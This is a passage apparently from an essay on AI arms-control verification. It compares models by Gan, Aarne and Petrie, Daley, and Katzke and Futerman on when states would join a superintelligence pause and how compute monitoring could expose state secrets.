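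The result depends on how dangerous it is to win alone. With Gan's payoffs, a secret program stops being tempting when its chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds 34%, compared with 20% in the baseline. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the threshold is one third if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation. Governments that put the risk well below one third are in a prisoners' dilemma and need monitoring that can detect cheating in time.

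Daley instead assumes that both sides keep competing and doubt that a lead would last. Even then, better monitoring can reduce the range of agreements both sides would accept, because methods that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from the data a state hands over. A record of when chips were busy or broken could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. The rival can keep the data and analyze them again years later with better AI.

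This builds on Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why arms control is rare. A state will sign only if monitoring reveals enough to prove compliance but not enough to endanger the state's security, and for some weapons no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Gan's model leaves out this harm to security, but we can use its numbers to estimate how much the harm could matter. The agreement can start only if monitoring costs each country no more than about 47 per unit, and the baseline cost is already 27 in money and effort. If the harm from exposed secrets adds more than about 20, no agreement is possible. A new technique that halved the original cost but exposed secrets worth more than 13.5 per unit would leave both countries worse off.

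Katzke and Futerman think this tradeoff is mild for superintelligence. They cite Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not woven into the wider economy. Missile silos fit that description, but biotechnology does not, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be closer to the silos because it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see, so a state would give away little that its rivals did not already know.

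Daley puts today's large clusters somewhere in between, because one cluster may serve customers, laboratories and the military at once. Later developments support Daley's view. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or get the same result with much less computing. Training methods have since become several times as efficient, and researchers now treat training across many small sites as a serious way to avoid detection.

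They also make different assumptions about who decides whether the evidence is good enough. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single rational actor that puts its survival first. Once both sides understood the danger, each would know that the other had no reason to cheat, and a record of compliance would build more trust. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, where domestic politics largely determined how much evidence was enough. Opponents of an agreement can call any remaining doubt unacceptable. The government then demands more access, its rival fears espionage and offers less data, and the doubt grows.

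Daley's main remedy is what the article calls filterability: a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and let the inspected state check what the system collected and kept. Nobody has shown that this can be done against a determined government. Daley also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring systems together before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban, but the pause in Gan's baseline can hold for less than two years.
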